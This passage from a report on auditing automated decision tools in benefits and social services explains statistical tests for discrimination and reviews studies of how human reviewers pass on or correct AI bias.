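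An auditor cannot identify the thresholds from search and success rates alone. Simoiu and colleagues give two hypothetical situations in which an auditor would observe the same figures. Officers search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. In one situation, the thresholds are 30 percent for the first group and 35 percent for the second, so officers discriminate against the first group. In the other, they are 30 and 25 percent, so officers discriminate against the second.

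The test chooses between such explanations by comparing many departments. It assumes that the average and spread of each curve combine one effect for race and another for the department, so racial differences follow the same pattern in every department. A benefits audit would have to make a similar assumption about its offices. That assumption could easily be wrong if, for example, one office served recent immigrants and another served families who had lived in the area for generations.

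Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone cannot determine the test's estimates. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says that running the test properly takes considerable statistical knowledge.

Gaebler and Goel's alternative finds discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate among those approved. They prove that this conclusion is correct under one main assumption, which is that the share of people who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as the estimated chance of success rises. The assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops.

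The combined test can fail if success is much easier to predict for one group than for the other. In one example, a lender uses the same threshold for everyone but approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other. Approved borrowers repay 62 percent of the time in the first group and 67 percent in the second. The test wrongly finds discrimination because the second group is approved less often but repays more often.

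The combined test can also miss discrimination. In the earlier example where the employer required a 58 percent chance from group B, that group had a lower approval rate but also a lower success rate. These two results conflict, so the test is inconclusive.

### A fraud model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model writes no text. Officials review the requests it flags and decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often officials then refused payment. In the table, 1 means the group's rate was the same as the comparison group's.

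| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

Being referred is bad for the claimant here, so a low success rate among a group's referrals suggests that the model referred that group too readily. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 much more often, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct, so the two comparisons agree for this group. They conflict for people aged 16 to 24.

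Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, so the outcome test shows no double standard. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so a larger share of them had legitimate requests checked. Officials' refusals are also an imperfect measure of fraud, since an official who was more suspicious of foreign claimants would make the model look more accurate.

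DWP judged that concern about discrimination was minimal, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It couldn't test for race because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. It requires a 70 percent response rate. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible nationality discrimination and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

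DWP mixes flagged requests with a random sample that includes low-risk ones and does not tell officials which requests the model flagged, a practice other offices could copy. The random sample lets the department check cases that the model would have let through, and hiding the flags reduces the chance that officials will refuse a request because the model flagged it.

### Reversals on appeal

A benefits office seldom learns what would have happened to someone it refused, but some claimants appeal. If appeal bodies overturn refusals of women more often than refusals of men, the office may be refusing more women who deserve benefits. Gaebler and Goel describe a similar test for racial bias in death sentences, which compares how often courts overturned the sentences for different combinations of the defendant's and victim's race.

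People choose whether to appeal, which complicates the audit. In the next example, every appeal reaches the right result, and one in ten of the people the office correctly refused still appeals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 300 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 50% | 20% |
| Appeals | 180 | 130 |
| Refusals reversed | 100 | 60 |
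| Share of appeals that succeed | 56% | 46% |
| Reversals per 100 refusals | 10 | 6 |

The office wrongly refuses group B 50 percent more often than group A, but group A appears to receive worse decisions by either measure of reversals because most of the wrongly refused people in group B never appeal. They may lack a lawyer, have trouble reading the letter or have already found another job. A vague letter from the drafting tool could also discourage appeals, which would make the refusals look more accurate.

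Each week, US states draw random samples of the unemployment claims they refused, and trained investigators examine whether each refusal was correct. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the records include the claimant's sex and race, whether the claimant appealed, and the result of any appeal. An auditor could therefore compare wrongful refusals by group among people who did not appeal. Department of Labor guidance shows that the sampling continued for cases from 2025.

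O'Rourke reports that between 9 and 19 percent of refusals over the past ten years were improper. The Department of Labor also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that the state had already corrected or that an appeal had reversed. An auditor comparing initial decisions should use the unadjusted rate. In the example above, the unadjusted rates are 20 and 30 percent. If all the appeals finished before the investigation, the adjusted rates would be 10 and 24 percent, and the gap would partly reflect who appealed.

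The samples are too small for many local comparisons. A state normally investigates about 150 refusals a year that concern why the claimant left a job. If 100 of those claimants are white and 50 are Black, and about 12 percent of refusals are wrong, the state could reliably detect a gap in error rates only if it were about 16 percentage points or more. Combining states or years would help, although the auditor should still compare similar claims.

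Appeals are a poor check on a tool like Nevada's because the tool drafts the appeal decisions. A reversal of the original refusal would be the tool's own recommendation, approved by a referee. To judge the tool's recommendations, an auditor would need results from a higher review body or a fresh review of the evidence.

### Deciding a random sample again

A blind review avoids relying on people to appeal. It works as follows:

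1. Draw cases at random from each group, including both approvals and refusals. Reviewing only refusals would miss undeserved approvals that favour one group.
2. Give experienced officials the original evidence, including the hearing transcript, but not the tool's summary, the draft or the signed decision. Remove names, titles and pronouns where they do not affect the claim.
3. Have two officials decide each case separately, and a third if they disagree.
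4. Compare how often the reviewers would have approved claims that the office refused, and the reverse, for each group. If the sample contains a larger share of refusals than the office's normal work, weight the results accordingly.

Reviewers will normally disagree with the office in some close cases, so the important figure is the difference between groups. Suppose the reviewers would have approved 14 percent of the men the office refused and 23 percent of the women. With 400 refusals from each group, the review could reliably detect a gap of about 8 points, so this 9-point gap would deserve serious attention. It could still partly reflect inframarginality, if more of the women's claims were close to the legal threshold. The auditor can check this by asking reviewers to rate how close each case was before they learn the result.

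Reviewers may still guess a claimant's group from a transcript, and they cannot consider evidence that nobody collected. Investigators in the unemployment programme can gather new facts, but their review is not designed to be blind, and in the 2024 programme data they did not interview the claimant in about half of the refusals over job separation. An office could combine the two methods by having one team contact claimants for missing evidence and another decide the completed, anonymised files.

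### Predicting housing placements from casenotes

Few published audits have tested language models against real outcomes in social services. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records of 471 people whom a charity's street outreach workers saw regularly between 2019 and 2021. Two sizes of Meta's Llama model predicted the best housing each person would reach by 2021: none, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing. The models received basic facts about each person and, in some tests, a summary of the workers' notes with names and most locations removed.

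The researchers also trained the larger Llama model on past cases and compared it with a random forest, a conventional prediction method. For each type of housing, they measured how far each group's rate of correct predictions differed from the overall rate.

| Model | Correct predictions | Average difference by group | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, untrained on these cases | 33.1% | 2.8 points | 8.8 points |
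| The same, with note summaries | 47.0% | 4.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Larger Llama, trained on past cases | 70.2% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| The same, with note summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |

Training made the larger model much more accurate but also increased the differences between groups. Adding the summaries reduced those differences with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers also told this model that the person's best housing placement before 2019 had been the most useful fact for prediction, its accuracy stayed the same but the largest difference rose to 47 points. The researchers suggest that earlier placements reflect unequal access to housing, so drawing attention to them can reinforce old disparities.

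Lee and colleagues' test was too small to support their conclusion that summaries can be added safely. They set aside 15 percent of the records for testing, or about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so the test probably included only about 14 women, spread across four housing outcomes. One or two different predictions could change a group's rate considerably.

Accuracy is also a limited measure here because the outcome may not reflect a person's needs. Someone may have stayed on the street because a landlord discriminated against them or because no suitable place was available. A model can predict this correctly from what happened to similar people, but an office that used the prediction to decide who should get housing could repeat the discrimination. To judge such recommendations, the auditor would need an independent assessment of each person's needs.

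## Testing the model together with the person who signs

Offices often respond to concerns about biased drafts by saying that a person makes the final decision. Nevada, for example, promises that a referee will review every draft. Human review matters to the public. In a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence* (2026) compared attitudes to AI notes with and without it. Describing the results in a CELCIS webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Jed Meers said that ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when the scenario did not mention a social worker checking the notes.

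Human review can remove a model's bias, leave it in place or add to it. Suppose a tool drafts a denial for the housekeeper and omits her two requests for day shifts. A referee who remembers her testimony can restore the requests and approve the claim, but one who checks only that the draft reads well and cites the right law will leave the omission in place. A referee can also add bias, for instance by doubting her account because of her accent or by giving other claimants the benefit of the doubt more often. An audit of the model alone ends with the draft, so its result would be the same whichever referee she had.

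### The same drafts with two different results

Suppose two offices use the same tool. At each office, it drafts decisions for 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally strong claims, and recommends approval for 60 percent of the men and 56 percent of the women. The reviewers then change some recommendations:

final approvals = drafted approvals − approvals changed to denials + denials changed to approvals

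| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted approvals at both offices | 600 | 560 | 4 points |
| First office: approvals changed to denials | 25 | 10 | |
| First office: denials changed to approvals | 25 | 40 | |
| **First office: final approvals** | 600 | 590 | 1 point |
| Second office: approvals changed to denials | 20 | 25 | |
| Second office: denials changed to approvals | 30 | 25 | |
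| **Second office: final approvals** | 610 | 560 | 5 points |

Reviewers at both offices overrode 5 percent of drafts for men and 5 percent for women. An auditor who knew only the override rates could not tell that one office had nearly closed the gap and the other had widened it.

The first office may still have a problem, because the women its reviewers approved may not be the ones the tool wrongly denied.

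### Choosing candidates with a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring recommendations. They analysed 1,526 shortlists by 528 people in the US, recruited online. The shortlists covered 16 jobs, half well paid and half poorly paid.

For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were qualified, and their names and club memberships suggested that two were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers check that participants were paying attention.

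All participants made the first shortlist without recommendations. In the next three rounds, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI system, in random order. Severely biased recommendations included every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real models favoured white candidates, and reversed it for some participants. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

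| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | Shortlists with more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant racial preference on their own, but closely followed the AI's preference in either direction. For low-paid jobs, they chose white-majority shortlists 85 percent of the time when a severely biased AI favoured white candidates, and 14 percent of the time when it favoured candidates of other races.

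Every shortlist in the analysis had three of the four qualified candidates, so one group always had two places and the other had one. The 90 percent figure is therefore not the share of places that went to white candidates. Under severe bias towards white candidates, the selection rates work out at about 95 percent for white candidates and 55 percent for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58.

Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates for well-paid jobs still lowered the chance of a white-majority shortlist by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but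 none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Real reviewers might do better than the participants, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. A referee has a statute to apply and can often find evidence that a draft is wrong. The results are most relevant to close cases, where either decision is defensible.

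Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the experiment's original 2,300 shortlists because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. This may make review look better than it is, since an office can't exclude the decisions of its inattentive reviewers.

### When the advice can be wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a randomised trial using questions with correct answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

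The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer questions alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They chose the suggestions in advance to create ten levels of accuracy, from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers who answered alone got 49 percent right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent) got 57 percent right, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent.

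To measure the effect of individual suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received wrong advice. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38 percent of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points, to roughly 20 percent. Wrong advice lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 percent, although only four of the questions were easy.

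The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and agreement did not differ significantly between better and worse chatbots. They also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of hard questions correctly.

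This trial measured accuracy, not group bias. The researchers varied the client's age or sex in 38 of the 45 questions and found no significant effect on the caseworkers' accuracy. However, they did not make the suggestions worse for one group. The participants advise applicants rather than decide claims.

The figures can still give a rough idea of what might happen if a tool made more mistakes for one group. Suppose its advice is wrong in 10 percent of men's cases and 20 percent of women's, and caseworkers respond to right and wrong advice as they did on those 35 questions.

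correct answers for men = 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 20 = 67.7 percent

correct answers for women = 0.8 × 73 + 0.2 × 20 = 62.4 percent

Human review would reduce the tool's accuracy gap between men and women from 10 points to about 5, without anyone treating them differently on purpose.

### How social workers check AI notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2026 study of AI transcription tools, based on 39 interviews in England and Scotland, shows how review can work in practice.

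Social workers varied widely in how thoroughly they checked the generated text. In the webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, said that some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system, while others checked every line and saved no time overall. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice* that some spent hours checking.

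Review caught some serious errors. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose tool had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client never mentioned. Another interviewee had seen notes on a child's file that contained the wrong names or a conversation about someone's cat. None of the interviewees thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. The interviews cannot show how often errors get into records.

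A reader can recognise a wrong name in a single record, but Parker warns that a small, persistent gender bias in summaries may be harder to spot.

Reviewers also need access to the original evidence. British officials use AI summaries of applicants' interviews when deciding asylum claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. An official who reads only the summary cannot restore a fact it omits, and the applicant, who might notice the omission, never sees the summary.

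Councils mostly evaluate how much time the tools save, although Bruff said that a few had examined them more closely and involved people with experience of care. One manager wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. If a council fills the saved time with extra visits, staff may have less time to check the notes.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), the government's new guidance for England, is not legally binding. Its press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), highlights a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63 percent. The release gives no results on bias or on how well staff corrected errors.

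### An experiment with the office's own reviewers

To measure how much bias its reviewers pass on, an office can plant a known disparity in the drafts it gives them and check how much remains in the versions they approve. Auditors can also use a planted disparity to check an audit's statistics.

1. **Prepare the cases.** The auditor chooses closed or invented cases, including many close ones, and makes a male and a female version of each. No planted draft should ever affect a real claim.
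2. **Assign the reviewers at random.** One group sees no drafts. A second sees neutral drafts, which make the same recommendation for both versions of a case. A third sees skewed drafts, which recommend approval more often for men.
3. **Copy normal working conditions.** Reviewers get the full file, the usual software and the usual amount of time. Each sees only one version of any case, and half of each reviewer's cases are women's. The auditor explains the full purpose afterwards, because people who know that the study concerns sex bias may check women's cases more carefully.
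4. **Compare the final decisions.** The auditor calculates the gap between men's and women's approval rates in each group of reviewers.

Random assignment separates the reviewers' own preferences from the effect of the drafts. *What You See Is What You Get* (2019) used similar reasoning in an earlier hiring experiment. The researchers fixed the gender mix of the candidates that participants saw, so they could attribute any remaining disparity to the participants' choices.

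The results might look like this:

| What reviewers see | Drafted approvals, men and women | Final approvals, men and women | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | – | 51% and 49% | 2 points |
| Neutral drafts | 50% and 50% | 51% and 50% | 1 point |
| Skewed drafts | 60% and 40% | 57% and 44% | 13 points |

The first row measures the reviewers' own gap, and the second shows whether having a draft changes it. The share of the planted disparity that reaches the final decisions is:

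share passed on = (gap with skewed drafts − gap with neutral drafts) ÷ planted gap

= (13 − 1) ÷ 20 = 60 percent

At that rate, a 4-point gap in real drafts would add about 2.4 points to the gap in final decisions. However, reviewers may pass on a larger share of a small disparity. A similar calculation for the well-paid jobs in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, comparing bias in opposite directions, shows that participants passed on about 81 percent of the severe bias and essentially all of the moderate bias. Extreme patterns may be easier to notice, so an office should not assume that reviewers will catch a subtle one.

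The planted gap has to be large because comparing one gap with another takes a lot of data. With 30 reviewers in each group and 40 cases per reviewer, each group would make 1,200 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 11 points in the gap between men and women. Detecting a 4-point change would take about eight times as many decisions.

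The auditor can also test wording by planting omissions in the drafts while keeping the recommendations the same. For example, the drafts could leave out women's requests for different shifts but include men's. If women's approvals fall, reviewers are relying on the draft's account of the facts even though they have the full file. A few cases with a clear right answer and a wrong recommendation would show whether reviewers catch mistakes equally often for men and women.

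Reviewers who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so the experiment could understate how much bias they pass on during a busy week.

### Tracking edits and overrides in live use

Once the tool is in use, the office can compare each draft with the signed decision and record every change, along with the claimant's group and the time the reviewer spent. It needs to calculate separate override rates for drafted denials and drafted approvals. In the earlier example, reviewers at the second office overturned 30 of the 400 drafted denials for men (7.5 percent) and 25 of the 440 for women (5.7 percent). They also overturned 3.3 percent of the drafted approvals for men and 4.5 percent of those for women, so both differences favoured men.

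If the tool's denials of men are wrong more often than its denials of women, reviewers should overturn more of them, so a difference in override rates doesn't prove that reviewers are biased. A blind review of a random sample of drafts can check whether the error rates differ. The sample should include drafts that reviewers approved unchanged, since errors they missed don't appear in the edit log.

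Counting edits is even less informative if staff have to make them. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said in the webinar that staff there must edit every AI note. The edit rate would then be 100 percent for everyone, whether a social worker had rewritten the assessment or corrected a comma. The auditor should separate edits to style from edits that restore a missing fact, remove an invented one or change how the draft describes the person.

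A disparity can remain even when reviewers make the same number of important edits for each group. Suppose drafts omit a relevant fact in 100 of 1,000 men's cases and 150 of 1,000 women's cases, and reviewers restore it in 50 cases in each group. The fact would still be missing from 50 men's files and 100 women's files, so the gap would still be 50 cases.

Staff may also choose when to use the tool. Parker reports that some social workers do not use AI transcription with certain families, so cases with and without AI notes may differ from the start. During a gradual rollout, a benefits office could avoid this problem by choosing at random which eligible cases receive a draft. It could then compare the gap between groups in cases with and without drafts to see how the tool changes the decisions people receive.
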